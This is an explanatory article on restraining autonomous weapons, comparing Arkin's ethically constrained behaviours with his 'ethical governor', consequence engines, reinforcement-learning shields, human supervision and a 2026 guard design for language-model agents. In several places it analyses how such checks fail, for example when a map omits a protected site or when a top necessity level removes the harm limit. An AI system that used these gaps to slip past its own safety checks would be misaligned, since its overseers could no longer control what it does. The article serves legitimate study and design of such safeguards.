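# Whether ethical restraint can be built into the control of autonomous weapons, or must come from monitoring

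## Where restraint can be placed in a weapon system

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Militaries already use several kinds, and since the early 2000s engineers, philosophers, lawyers and governments have argued over what could keep these weapons from killing people the law protects. In 2007 the roboticist Ronald Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed ethical behavioural control, which means designing each part of an armed robot's control software so that it never produces an unlawful use of force. Rival proposals rely on separate software that checks the robot's output, on a human supervisor, or on refusing to let machines do the killing at all.

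### What makes a weapon autonomous

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war and monitors new weapons, treats activation as the line between what the user does and what the weapon does. According to its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a person switches the weapon on, and the weapon applies force when its sensors detect heat, movement, shape or radio signals that match a "target profile". This is a general description of a kind of target, such as the radar signature and speed of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore does not know exactly what the weapon will strike, when or where.

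A weapon can meet the ICRC's definition without artificial intelligence. Landmines meet it, as do the close-in guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship and some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until their sensors find a target. The definition excludes drones that only navigate by themselves, missiles that lock on to a target a person has already chosen, and software that recommends targets to human decision-makers.

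Governments define autonomous weapons very differently. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) compares twelve official definitions. Britain kept the term for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which no weapon could do at the time. France required a total absence of human supervision, and China required that nobody be able to stop the weapon once it had started. A ship's missile-defence gun that an operator can switch off is autonomous under the ICRC's definition but not under France's or China's. Taddeo and Blanchard object that a government using a narrow definition can renounce autonomous weapons while still developing most of the systems that worry its critics.

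The gap narrowed on 4 September 2026, when a United Nations group of government experts adopted a common description by consensus. The legal scholar Aurel Sari quotes and examines it in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The description covers any combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without intervention by a human operator. According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, the group's chair stated for the record that capability governs the whole description and that what a system was designed for is irrelevant. On that reading, a weapon that can attack without approval appears to count even while its crew keeps an approval step switched on.

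The chair also distinguished between a commander identifying a particular enemy formation beforehand and a commander naming a class of targets from which the system picks. Naming a class does not exclude a weapon from the description of an autonomous weapon. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a superseded draft, states more bluntly that a weapon can be autonomous even though a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. The robots Arkin had in mind are also autonomous weapons, even though they would follow rules that people wrote in advance.

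Sari thinks the agreed wording is loose about what counts as a "weapon system". In a network of sensors, computers and launchers, one device may find a target, another confirm it and a third fire, and different devices may fill these roles in the next attack. It is then hard to specify in advance which devices make up the system, and so which software a designer would have to constrain.

### How a behaviour-based robot works

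Arkin's proposal comes out of behaviour-based robotics, in which engineers build a robot's control system from many small units. Each unit is a behaviour, which Dellaert, in *Behavior-Based Control*, draws as a box with sensory input going in and a pattern of motor actions coming out. The input is the stimulus and the output is the response. Briggs (2010), in *Governing Lethal Behavior*, a lecture on Arkin's work, uses a robot with one simple rule: if it detects an obstacle it stops, and otherwise it drives ahead. In Arkin's notation the behaviour is a function β that turns a stimulus s into a response r:

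β(s) → r

The stimulus has two parts, s = (p, λ), where p is the class of thing perceived, such as "obstacle", and λ is the certainty of the perception. Each behaviour also has a threshold, τ, and produces the null response (no action) when λ is below τ. If the threshold for stopping is 0.7 and the camera detects an obstacle with certainty 0.4, the stopping behaviour does nothing and the robot may hit something. For a behaviour that fires a gun, τ is the confidence in a target's identity that the system must reach before force is permitted. A high threshold here favours safety, because the gun does not fire at a doubtful target.

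Most robots run several behaviours at once, and their responses can conflict. A coordination function settles the conflict by selecting one response or blending several into a single action. The full expression is

ρ = C(G × B(S))

where S is the set of current stimuli, B the set of behaviours, G a set of weights (gains) on their responses, C the coordination function, and ρ the overt response, which is the action the robot actually carries out. Suppose that one behaviour produces a forward speed of one metre per second and another produces zero because of an obstacle. A coordination function that selects the stopping response halts the robot. One that averages the two with equal weights sends it toward the obstacle at half a metre per second, a speed that neither behaviour produced.

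Control of this kind is reactive, meaning that perception leads straight to action with little or no stored model of the world. It is quick and copes well with changing surroundings. In deliberative control, the machine plans and reasons explicitly. A deliberative robot might consult a floor plan and work out a route around the obstacle before moving. It can use knowledge that a purely reactive robot cannot, but it usually takes longer. Arkin's design is a hybrid, with a planning layer above a layer of reactive behaviours.

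Dellaert warns that "reactive" is an overloaded term that can describe learned skills, though roboticists often use it for pure reflexes, as this section does. In this literature, "deliberative" describes planning done by software alone, although the word can suggest a person thinking a matter over.

### What the law requires of an attack

Three rules from the laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, recur throughout the debate. Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The rule of precautions in attack requires those who plan or carry out an attack to do everything feasible to verify the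 target and minimise civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

Rules of engagement are a force's own orders on when its members may or must use force. They can be stricter than the law. For example, a commander may forbid all fire across a river, even at a lawful target. They can also require a unit to shoot in certain circumstances, which the laws of war do not. Briggs explains that Arkin's constraints therefore come in two forms, prohibitions that block an action and obligations that require one. The prohibitions derived from the laws of war change little between missions, while rules of engagement change with the orders.

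The legal duties fall on people. The ICRC holds that commanders and other users must themselves determine whether an attack is lawful, though machines may carry out technical tasks for them. Autonomy makes this harder because the user must decide before knowing the target. The ICRC concludes that anyone who activates such a weapon must be satisfied that every strike it might make would be lawful, wherever and whenever it is active. That is manageable for a weapon that attacks only incoming missiles over open sea for an hour, but far less so for one that operates in a city for several days.

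### People in, on and out of the loop

Military writers classify weapons by a person's role in the "loop" of finding, selecting and attacking a target. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody intervenes between activation and strike. A weapon acts autonomously in the last two cases, and a weapon that cannot attack without approval is not an autonomous weapon.

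A missile-defence gun is on the loop if an operator watches it, while a landmine is out of the loop because no one supervises it. According to the ICRC, operators supervise almost all current autonomous weapons except mines in real time, and militaries mostly use these weapons where no civilians are present, against objects such as missiles, radars and warships. It also sees those limits loosening, as militaries use the weapons against more kinds of targets and in more situations.

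Military planners have long wanted weapons that can attack with or without a human making the final decision. In a 2007 call for proposals, which Briggs quotes from Arkin, the US Army left the final decision on attacking a target to the human operator. It also asked that "fully autonomous engagement without human intervention" be considered, under conditions set by the user.

The middle category is the least precise. An operator with ten seconds to stop an attack and one with a tenth of a second are both nominally on the loop, but only the first has time to intervene. Governments disagree about how much human involvement the law requires, and this disagreement underlies much of the dispute over the standard of meaningful human control. As the expert group was finishing its text in September 2026, Turkey stated for the record that references to control and human judgement should not be read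 as requiring constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

### Four places for restraint

The example of the robot and its obstacle shows where restraint can be placed. To prevent collisions, an engineer can write every behaviour so that none moves the robot forward when something is in the way, or leave the behaviours alone and install a check just before the motors that blocks any command that would cause a collision. A person can stand by with a stop button or approve each movement. The owner can also decide not to run the robot in a room with people in it.

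Arkin's 2007 report *Governing Lethal Behavior* recommended two software measures for an armed robot, "post facto suppression of unethical behavior" and behavioural design with ethical constraints "from the onset". A component called the ethical governor carries out the suppression. It examines each proposed lethal action after the behaviours' responses have been combined and blocks the impermissible ones. Ethical behavioural control acts earlier, inside the behaviours themselves. Briggs likens the behavioural approach to the instruction "Don't shovel too much coal to begin with!" for a steam engine, and the ethical governor to James Watt's governor, which kept the engine from running too fast.

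The report also recommended an adaptive component that would restrict the robot after an unethical act, and a mechanism for advising operators about their responsibility for deploying the robot. In Briggs's account, this mechanism also lets operators override the system. Arkin's complete design therefore gives people a role, although its main restraints are software.

Choosing between constrained behaviours and a software monitor is an engineering decision about where in the processing the restraint acts, since code does the restraining either way. The choice between a software monitor and a human one determines who, if anyone, exercises judgement over the attack. These two choices are often confused because "monitor" means a piece of software in Arkin's text and usually a person in public debate.

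Evidence against one of these choices may not count against another. If operators grow tired and miss errors, the case for human supervision is weaker, but the case for the governor is unaffected. If a camera mistakes a farmer's tool for a rifle, that counts against both of Arkin's software measures and gives no reason to prefer either, because both depend on what the robot perceives and how certain it is.

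### Who holds each position

Arkin is the main proponent of both behavioural restraint and the software check, or governor, which he developed further than the behavioural method. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* sets out his argument for both. He is convinced that robots can behave more ethically than human soldiers, though he does not expect them to be perfectly ethical.

The ICRC and many governments hold that people must supervise these weapons and keep making the judgements that the law assigns to them. In a joint statement at the UN General Assembly in 2022, seventy states similarly stressed the need for appropriate human control and judgement. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots opposes delegating killing to machines at all, as do academic critics such as the roboticist Noel Sharkey and the philosopher Robert Sparrow, whom Taddeo and Blanchard list among those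 calling for a ban. One argument against delegation is that a machine's decision to kill violates the dignity of the person killed, however accurate the machine is.

These positions overlap. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC accepts autonomous attacks on objects such as tanks and warships, under human control, but calls for a complete ban on autonomous weapons that target people. In August 2026 the ICRC's president and the UN Secretary-General jointly called the autonomous targeting of humans a "moral red line" (Al-Monitor, 2026). Most states set a precedent for this distinction in 1997, when they banned anti-personnel mines but left anti-vehicle mines legal. Earlier rules on fencing, monitoring and self-deactivation of anti-personnel mines had proved too weak.

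No comparable treaty exists for autonomous weapons in general. A conference in Geneva in November 2026 was to decide whether to begin negotiating one, but it did not agree to do so. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status open.

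## The case for building restraint into each behaviour

Arkin developed ethical behavioural control during a three-year project for the US Army Research Office, which gave him a $300,000 grant, according to *Communications of the ACM*. One part of the project was an opinion survey. The other was an artificial "conscience", which the final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), describes as limiting a robot's actions according to the laws of war, the rules of engagement and other requirements. Arkin set out the behavioural part of this design in section 5.2.2 of his 2007 report, *Governing Lethal Behavior*. The idea draws on military training, in which soldiers rehearse lawful responses to particular cues before meeting those cues in combat.

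### The design goal

An armed robot can produce many responses, and most of them, such as turning or sending a report, harm nobody. Arkin's formulas concern the lethal ones. Let P_lethal be the set of lethal responses that the robot's software can produce, and P_l-ethical the set of lethal responses that the laws of war and the rules of engagement permit. The design goal is to make the two sets equal:

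P_lethal = P_l-ethical

To reach this goal, the designer imposes a condition on every behaviour that can use lethal force. Let β_i be one of these behaviours, s a stimulus, r_i the behaviour's response to it, and P_l-unethical the set of lethal responses that the law or the orders forbid. For every stimulus s, it must be true that

β_i(s) → r_i, with r_i ∉ P_l-unethical

The symbol ∉ means "is not a member of". In words, no stimulus may lead the behaviour to an unethical lethal response. The behaviour can still produce the null response or a harmless one, such as moving closer.

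A robot that never fires satisfies the condition on each behaviour, but it misses the design goal because it cannot produce the lethal responses that the law permits. The equation therefore contains a military requirement as well as an ethical one. Arkin hopes to save civilian lives "ideally without erosion of mission performance", but the two aims can conflict. Raising a behaviour's certainty threshold from 0.90 to 0.99 prevents some wrongful attacks but also makes the robot hold fire against some combatants.

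Whether a lethal response is ethical depends on the situation. Firing on a soldier is lawful while he is fighting but unlawful once he has surrendered. A designer therefore has to include tests that distinguish such situations in the behaviour itself, rather than just delete forbidden responses from a list.

Those tests work on what the robot perceives, which may differ from what is in front of it. If the camera classifies a civilian as a combatant with certainty 0.97, a behaviour with a threshold of 0.95 fires without breaking any of its rules. Even if the certainties are well calibrated, so that 95 per cent of identifications made with certainty 0.95 are correct, one in twenty at that level is wrong. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012) state in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* that their research assumes accurate target identification, which they considered beyond the state of the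 art in most situations. They expected machines to surpass human performance eventually, through faster processing, more kinds of sensor and data from many viewpoints.

The words "for every stimulus" also make the condition hard to verify. Suppose a behaviour depends on only thirty yes-or-no facts, such as whether a person is carrying a weapon or standing near a hospital. Those facts can combine in more than a billion ways, so engineers could not test them all. They would have to examine the behaviour's rules and show that none of them permits an unlawful response.

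This helps to explain why Arkin barred opaque machine learning from the ethical components. An engineer can read a rule such as "if the person has raised both hands, do not fire" and work out which stimuli it covers, but nobody can read the millions of weights in a neural network that way. But a robot built today would probably still use a neural network to recognise people and weapons, so the transparent rules would act on the output of an opaque component.

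### An attack as a composite behaviour

Arkin illustrates the method with a composite behaviour, which is assembled from several simpler ones. For example, an armed ground robot with a certainty threshold of 0.9 might detect a figure at the far end of a street and classify it as an enemy combatant with certainty 0.6. Because 0.6 is below the threshold, the behaviour makes the robot hold fire and investigate, perhaps by driving to a better viewpoint or using another sensor. Arkin and colleagues describe such tactics as an alternative to "shooting first and asking questions later".

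If the closer view shows a farmer with a shovel, the certainty falls and the robot never proposes an attack. If the certainty rises to 0.93, and if the orders call for force and no prohibition applies, the behaviour selects a proportionate response. It searches for the combination of weapon, firing pattern and point of aim that is likely to stop the combatant with the least harm to civilians. It can also hold fire if every option would cause too much harm.

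After firing, the robot assesses the person again. If the person is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, the behaviour ends the attack. Otherwise the sequence repeats, with a new check before each use of force.

The investigating step is the clearest practical difference from a robot that relies on the ethical governor alone. When the governor blocks a shot, it substitutes the null response or an acceptable alternative and notifies the planning layer, which may then plan another action. The composite behaviour already includes an alternative for doubtful targets, so the robot goes straight to gathering information. However, the composite behaviour does not control what other behaviours do at the same moment, and a coordination function could still blend several permissible responses into an impermissible action.

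### Why prevention might be safer than a later check

In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, a short paper on robots in general, Arkin calls for engineers to build in ethical behaviour "from the onset, not as a post hoc activity". In a weapon, this would guard against the failure of a separate check such as the governor. Arkin and colleagues call the governor a "bolt-on component". It sits between the robot's control system and its actuators, the parts that move it and fire its weapons. In their simulated trials, the underlying behaviours had no ethical restraint and by default proposed a lethal attack on any enemy target the system had identified. If the governor failed, nothing in those behaviours would stop an unlawful shot, whereas constrained behaviours would not have proposed it.

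Arkin would keep the governor as a second check, but how much the two measures reinforce each other depends on whether they fail for the same reasons. Suppose a robot with unconstrained behaviours proposes 100 unlawful attacks and its governor blocks 90 of them. Engineers then constrain the behaviours, and the robot proposes only ten. If the governor still blocks nine out of ten, one unlawful attack gets through instead of ten. But in all ten remaining cases, the robot may have misidentified a civilian as a combatant. The governor receives the same misidentification, so it may block none of them, and ten unlawful attacks get through as before. Constraining the behaviours therefore helps most when their own rules were at fault, and very little when perception was.

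A second argument is that a robot does not need to protect itself. A soldier who hesitates over an uncertain target may die, and fear of dying can push him to fire early. Arkin points out that a commander can sacrifice a robot, so its designers can give it a weak drive for self-preservation or none at all. The robot can then carry out the investigating step, in which it approaches an unidentified person, accepts the risk of being shot, and waits until the certainty reaches a high threshold. The argument is weaker when waiting endangers somebody else, such as the people in a convoy who depend on the robot to react quickly to an attacker.

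The third argument is that a remote human supervisor may be too slow or out of contact. Arkin quotes the military writer Thomas Adams, who predicted in 2002 that weapons would become "too fast, too small, too numerous" for humans to direct. A remote supervisor also needs a communications link, which an enemy can jam and terrain can interrupt. Restraint built into the robot keeps working when the link fails and takes no longer than the robot's own processing. Requiring a weapon to hold fire when it loses contact with its operator is reasonable for many missions, but harder to accept for a system that defends people against incoming missiles.

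Only the first of these arguments favours constrained behaviours over a governor. The second and third support putting restraint in software rather than relying on the people who operate or supervise the weapon. They also apply to a governor, because it too is on board the robot, works at machine speed and has no life of its own to protect.

### Could robots act more humanely than soldiers?

Arkin's claim that robots could obey the laws of war better than people do underlies both of his software measures. In 2008 he told *The New York Times* that this was his "research hypothesis", a remark quoted by the publisher of his book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. Arkin gives several reasons for this besides robots' lack of any need for self-preservation. Robots could carry sensors that people lack, such as radar that sees through walls, and combine information from many sources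 faster. Designers could leave out anger and fear. A robot working alongside soldiers could also record and report their violations, and its presence alone might discourage some of them.

Another reason is "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information into what they already believe and ignore what contradicts it. Arkin says this probably played a part when the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He thinks robots need not share the weakness.

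Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes mainly from a 2006 Army Surgeon General's survey of US soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10 per cent reported mistreating civilians, and those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to do so as those with low levels. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and 45 per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant. More than a quarter of each group had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond, despite having received ethical training.

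These figures support Arkin's view that human conduct leaves room for improvement. They are weaker evidence about unlawful killing, which ethical behavioural control addresses, because the 10 per cent had damaged property unnecessarily or had hit or kicked someone. The survey also offers no comparison with robots, since none had fought under similar conditions. Arkin wrote that it was too early to tell whether the project would succeed.

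Arkin also cites S. L. A. Marshall's 1947 account of interviews with 400 American soldiers, of whom only 15 per cent had fired at enemy positions although 80 per cent had the opportunity. Historians have disputed these figures, but if they are even roughly right, many soldiers held back from killing without any order to do so. Arkin treats this as a sign of how difficult it is to create effective fighters. Reluctance to kill is also a form of restraint, though, and a robot has only the restraint its designers give it.

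Arkin and colleagues concede that they cannot yet model compassion, and that some people may consider this a serious defect in a battlefield robot. They respond that the laws of war already require much of what a compassionate person would do, including protecting civilians and the wounded, so a robot that strictly follows them acts compassionately. This argument doesn't cover compassion beyond what the law requires, such as a soldier's decision to spare a lawful target out of pity.

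Outperforming soldiers might not satisfy the public either. Arkin reports that in the Army project's online survey, which closed in October 2007, 66 per cent of participants wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers, and 56 per cent found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take human life. The typical participant was a Western man in his twenties or thirties who liked technology and robots, so a representative sample might well have been more critical. However, 59 per cent thought autonomous robots should have the right to refuse orders they judge unethical. Ethical behavioural control would have much the same effect, because a robot that cannot produce an unlawful lethal response cannot carry out an order that requires one.

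### The ethical adaptor

The ethical adaptor is the part of Arkin's design that restricts the robot after an unethical act. It uses a number called "guilt", which starts low and can only rise during a mission. Arkin and colleagues stress that the word does not imply that the robot feels anything. They chose guilt over shame because psychologists associate guilt with a particular act and with the motivation to behave differently afterwards.

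Before the robot fires, the governor estimates the collateral damage, which includes casualties among noncombatants and friendly forces and damage to civilian buildings. After the attack, the robot estimates the actual damage from its own sensors, reports from people on the ground and other intelligence. If the second estimate exceeds the first by more than a set margin, the adaptor raises the robot's guilt value. Criticism from operators can also raise it.

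The amount added after an attack is

guilt added = a × (H − θ)

Here H is a weighted total of four kinds of harm, adjusted by input from the operator: friendly casualties, noncombatant casualties, noncombatant casualties beyond what the target's military importance allowed, and building damage beyond what that importance allowed. θ is a guilt threshold set for each robot before the mission. The factor a lies between 0 and 1 and is lower for more important missions.

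In one simulated mission, an unmanned helicopter carries guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun. It bombs an enemy unit after predicting no civilian deaths and no excessive damage to buildings. Ground forces then find two dead noncombatants, and the aircraft detects a badly damaged civilian building nearby. Each death adds 1 point of guilt, underestimating casualties adds 50 and underestimating building damage adds 25, for a total of 77. A mission factor of 0.75 reduces this to 57.75, out of a maximum of 100.

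Each class of weapon has its own guilt threshold, and the most destructive weapons have the lowest thresholds. As guilt rises, the robot loses its weapons class by class for the rest of the mission. Another attack with the same results would take the total to 115.5, above the maximum, and all the weapons would shut down. The robot could then continue only in roles such as reconnaissance until the military had reviewed the mission. An operator might be able to override the restriction, but would have to accept responsibility explicitly and submit to an external review.

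The one-way rule is a sensible safeguard because a fault in the adaptor can take away the robot's weapons unnecessarily, but the adaptor can never give the robot more freedom to kill than it had at the start. The adaptor's main limitation is that it acts only after harm has occurred and someone has noticed. In the simulated mission, ground forces found the bodies. If nobody had looked, the robot would have registered only the damaged building and added 18.75 points instead of 57.75.

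The mission factor is harder to defend. With a factor of 0.25, the same two deaths and the same damaged building would have added only 19.25 points. The adaptor responds mainly to a failed prediction, and an important mission does not make the robot's next prediction more reliable, even though proportionality allows more expected harm when the expected military advantage is greater. The weights are also questionable. Friendly casualties had an infinite weight, so a single one would have shut down every weapon, while each noncombatant death counted for 1 point before the penalty for underestimating. Arkin and colleagues say they chose these numbers arbitrarily to demonstrate the mechanism and do not recommend them for real missions.

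The adaptor they built also leaves the robot's behaviours unchanged. After a wrongful attack, it takes away weapons but does not raise the certainty threshold of the behaviour that led to the attack or correct whatever caused the error. A robot that mistook a civilian for a combatant could make the same mistake again with a smaller weapon.

### How far Arkin took the design

In the 2007 report, Arkin described his design for ethical behavioural control as "initial thoughts". He called the work as a whole "very preliminary and subject to major revision" in the conclusion, which the security writer Bruce Schneier excerpted in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (Schneier, 2008).

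Arkin's team on the Army project went on to build several of the other components. His final report, from September 2009, lists the governor, the guilt mechanism and the mechanism for advising operators, which he named the responsibility advisor. The team demonstrated them in MissionLab, the laboratory's software for specifying and simulating robot missions. The report includes ethical behavioural control only as a design recommendation.

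A year later Arkin still counted among the "daunting problems remaining" the need for mechanisms to ensure that intelligent behaviours respond only within "rigorously defined ethical boundaries". Section 5.2.2 places this same condition on each behaviour. He listed translating the law into a form that machines can use and telling combatants from noncombatants as separate unsolved problems, and a constrained behaviour would need solutions to both.

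In the simulated trials of the governor, the behaviours proposed to attack every identified enemy. The trials therefore tested whether a later check could stop an unlawful attack, not whether engineers can write behaviours that never propose one. Arkin told Robohub that his group had also developed an "intervening" version of the governor for health care, to help manage the relationship between a patient and a caregiver.

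## The case for a software check on every lethal action

Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009) describe a working prototype of the ethical governor in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*. They call the governor a "deliberate bottleneck", meant to force a second opinion before the robot uses lethal force.

Ethical behavioural control restrains each behaviour separately, whereas the governor tests only the action that results from combining them. The governor can therefore stop an impermissible action even when each behaviour that contributed to it was permissible on its own.

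### How the governor reasons

The governor stores each rule as a constraint. This is a record that marks the rule as a prohibition or an obligation and gives its origin, a plain-language description and a logical formula. For example, a prohibition that protects cultural property has the formula

TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

where "discriminated" means that the system has identified the target with sufficient certainty. Constraints from the laws of war stay in a long-term memory, which nobody can change without special "two-key" permission. The rules of engagement for the current mission go into a short-term memory.

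The governor considers an attack only if somebody has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and if there is a military need. When the behaviours propose an attack, the governor converts information from sensors, maps and orders into short statements such as "target within kill zone". It then works through the constraints in a fixed order:

1. It compares the certainty of the target's identity with the mission's certainty threshold. Below the threshold, the robot may not fire.
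2. It evaluates every active prohibition. If even one applies, it suppresses the attack.
3. It evaluates the obligations. At least one must call for lethal force, or it suppresses the attack.
4. It searches for a weapon and a release position that would stop the target with an acceptable level of harm to civilians. If it finds none, it suppresses the attack.

After the governor suppresses a lethal action, the robot continues its mission, and the governor reports which constraint was responsible so that the planning layer or a human commander can choose another course. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the governor reclassifies the target as a noncombatant and notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner.

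A single violated prohibition blocks an attack, however many obligations call for it. Even if an attack violates no prohibition, the governor allows it only when an obligation calls for force. The robot is therefore more restricted than a soldier, who may often shoot at a lawful target without an order. The laws of war never require anyone to shoot, so the obligation has to come from the rules of engagement, and the robot holds fire if a commander forgets to enter that obligation.

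Forgetting a prohibition is more dangerous, because the attack may then pass every other test. Missing information can have the same effect, even though doubt about a target's identity blocks an attack. If the map omits a cemetery, the governor never generates the statement that the target is near a cultural landmark, so the formula above is false and the attack can go ahead.

### Two simulated missions

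Arkin and colleagues tested the prototype on a simulated unmanned aircraft that was hunting enemy forces along a fixed flight path. It carried four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound GBU-12 bombs. It could attack groups of soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside two designated kill zones.

In one scenario, the aircraft finds enemy soldiers attending a funeral at a cemetery inside a kill zone. The behaviours propose an attack. The governor establishes that the target is an identified group of enemy soldiers in the kill zone, but also that it is near a cultural landmark. Attacks near cultural landmarks are prohibited, so the governor suppresses the attack and reports why.

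In the other scenario, the aircraft finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. No prohibition rules out the attack altogether, and the mission includes the obligation "Enemy convoys must be engaged", so the governor searches for a way to attack. It rejects a release position from which a GBU-12 bomb would damage the hospital, and eventually allows the attack from one that spares both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

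The governor permits the risk to the taxi under a table that links military necessity, rated from 1 to 5, to tolerated harm. The table allows no collateral damage at level 1, low damage at level 2, medium damage at levels 3 and 4, and high damage at level 5. The targets in these missions were at level 2. Arkin and colleagues call the values "purely hypothetical", and whether any table could capture the legal test of proportionality is a separate question. Even as an illustration, though, the table gives great power to whoever sets the necessity level. It has no category above "high", so at level 5 it never blocks an attack, and only the prohibitions still protect civilians.

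The search may also miss the least harmful way to stop a target, because it minimises harm only for the most effective weapon that can meet the limit. It starts with the most effective weapon and tries a weaker one only if the first cannot meet the limit. In the prototype's invented statistics, a GBU-12 has a 90 per cent chance of stopping a small convoy and endangers noncombatants within 2,000 feet. A Hellfire has a 20 per cent chance but endangers them only within 20 feet. In the convoy scenario, four Hellfires would together have had about a 59 per cent chance, if each missile's chance was independent, and might well have spared the taxi. The governor never compared the two options, because the bomb had already met the limit.

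The two missions show that the software can apply its rules in the intended order. They provide no evidence about how it would perform in combat, because no real aircraft flew and no real sensor had to recognise anything. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, point out that the scenarios supplied the necessary information about targets in advance. Human pilots did not fly the same missions for comparison, so the results cannot support Arkin's hypothesis that robots could follow the laws of war better than soldiers. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that researchers who hand in such a project get "little or no feedback", and that only the Pentagon could say whether it would use the design.

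### Predicting the consequences of an action

Arkin's governor mostly compares an action with rules. Alan Winfield's team at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory built a check that simulates an action's consequences, which Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) call a "consequence engine" in *Towards an Ethical Robot*. Every half-second, it simulates about 30 possible actions, each ten seconds into the future, and scores the danger to the robot and to anyone nearby.

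In the team's example, a robot and a person are both heading towards a hole. Safety scores 0 for danger, a low-speed collision 4 and a fall into the hole 10. If the robot stops, it scores 0 and the person scores 10. If it turns into the person's path, both score 4. The engine protects the robot when all the robot's actions are equally safe for the person, and otherwise chooses the action least dangerous for the person. The robot therefore risks a collision to prevent the person's fall.

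The team tested this with small wheeled robots, using other robots in place of people. With one "human" in danger, the robot prevented the fall in every run. With two in danger, it saved one in 16 of 33 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14. Winfield (2014), in a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, explains that in the failed runs the robot had time to save one of them, but it started towards one "human", switched to the other and reached neither. The team had left out a rule for choosing between them because it thought ethicists, rather than engineers, should decide it.

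These failures matter for any check that re-evaluates from scratch at each moment. The robot followed its latest prediction each time it changed direction, but the changes together wasted the time it needed for a rescue. A tie-breaking rule, or a small penalty for abandoning a rescue, might have prevented this.

Unlike Arkin's, these trials used real robots, but they also avoided the problem of perception. The hole was virtual, and the researchers gave the robot its location. An external tracking system supplied the positions of the "humans". The simulations ran on a laptop, and the engine assumed that each "human" would keep moving in a straight line, which soldiers and civilians under fire are unlikely to do.

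### Proving that a check follows its rules

A separate check is small compared with the rest of a robot's software, so engineers may be able to prove properties of it that they could not prove of the whole machine. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rebuilt the consequence engine as a program suitable for model checking, which examines every possible execution of a program.

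They first placed the engine in a simulated world of 25 squares with a hole in the middle, a robot and two "humans". They could not prove that nobody would fall in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person in danger. They did prove that if the system registered that a person was in danger and that the robot had a safe path to that person, the person would not fall in. One "human" never fell in, and the other fell in with a probability of about 72 per cent.

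They then tested the engine without specifying a world. It had to choose among four abstract actions, each of which could lead to any combination of four outcomes, such as a person falling into the hole or the robot colliding with something, which gives 65,536 cases. Model checking showed that the engine selected an action predicted to leave a person in the hole only if every other action was too.

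Engineers could seek a similar proof for Arkin's governor, for example that it never permits an attack when the available statements violate a prohibition. The proof would cover the reasoning from those statements to the decision, but not whether the statements were true or the prohibitions were right. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their own engine has corresponding limits, since it depends on the quality of its simulator and people must set its priorities in advance. It also looks only one action ahead, so it may choose an action that leaves only unethical options afterwards.

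### Shields for machines that learn

Computer scientists have addressed that last problem with shielding, a method for software that learns by trial and error from rewards (reinforcement learning). In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) construct a shield in advance from a formal statement of what must never happen and a simplified model of how the environment can respond to the machine's actions. The shield forbids an action only if it could endanger safety.

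The method builds the shield by treating safety as a game between the machine and its environment. The machine wins if it never enters an unsafe state, whatever the environment does. The shield therefore has to exclude states that look safe but from which the environment could later force the machine into an unsafe one. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car approaching a cliff, which the shield has to slow while the car can still stop. For an armed robot, a comparable rule might keep it out of positions from which it could defend a convoy only by firing into a crowd.

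A shield can either correct an unsafe action after the learner has chosen it, as Arkin's governor does, or give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. The second arrangement resembles ethical behavioural control because the learner never proposes a forbidden action, but the restraint is still in a separate component.

The guarantee holds largely regardless of how the learner works inside, but it depends on a model that allows for everything the environment might do. Engineers can write such a model for a water tank or a car on a known road. An enemy who hides, deceives and invents new tactics is much harder to model, and if the model allows for every conceivable trick, the shield may block almost everything the robot could do.

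### Governors published in 2026

Researchers are still designing governors, now mostly for care robots, industrial machines and AI systems based on language models. In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) object to systems that pursue a goal and apply ethical restraint in a single opaque program. Their design, GRACE, has three parts. A moral module uses explicit logic to determine which types of action are permissible, a decision-making module pursues the goal within those limits, and a guard blocks any action outside them.

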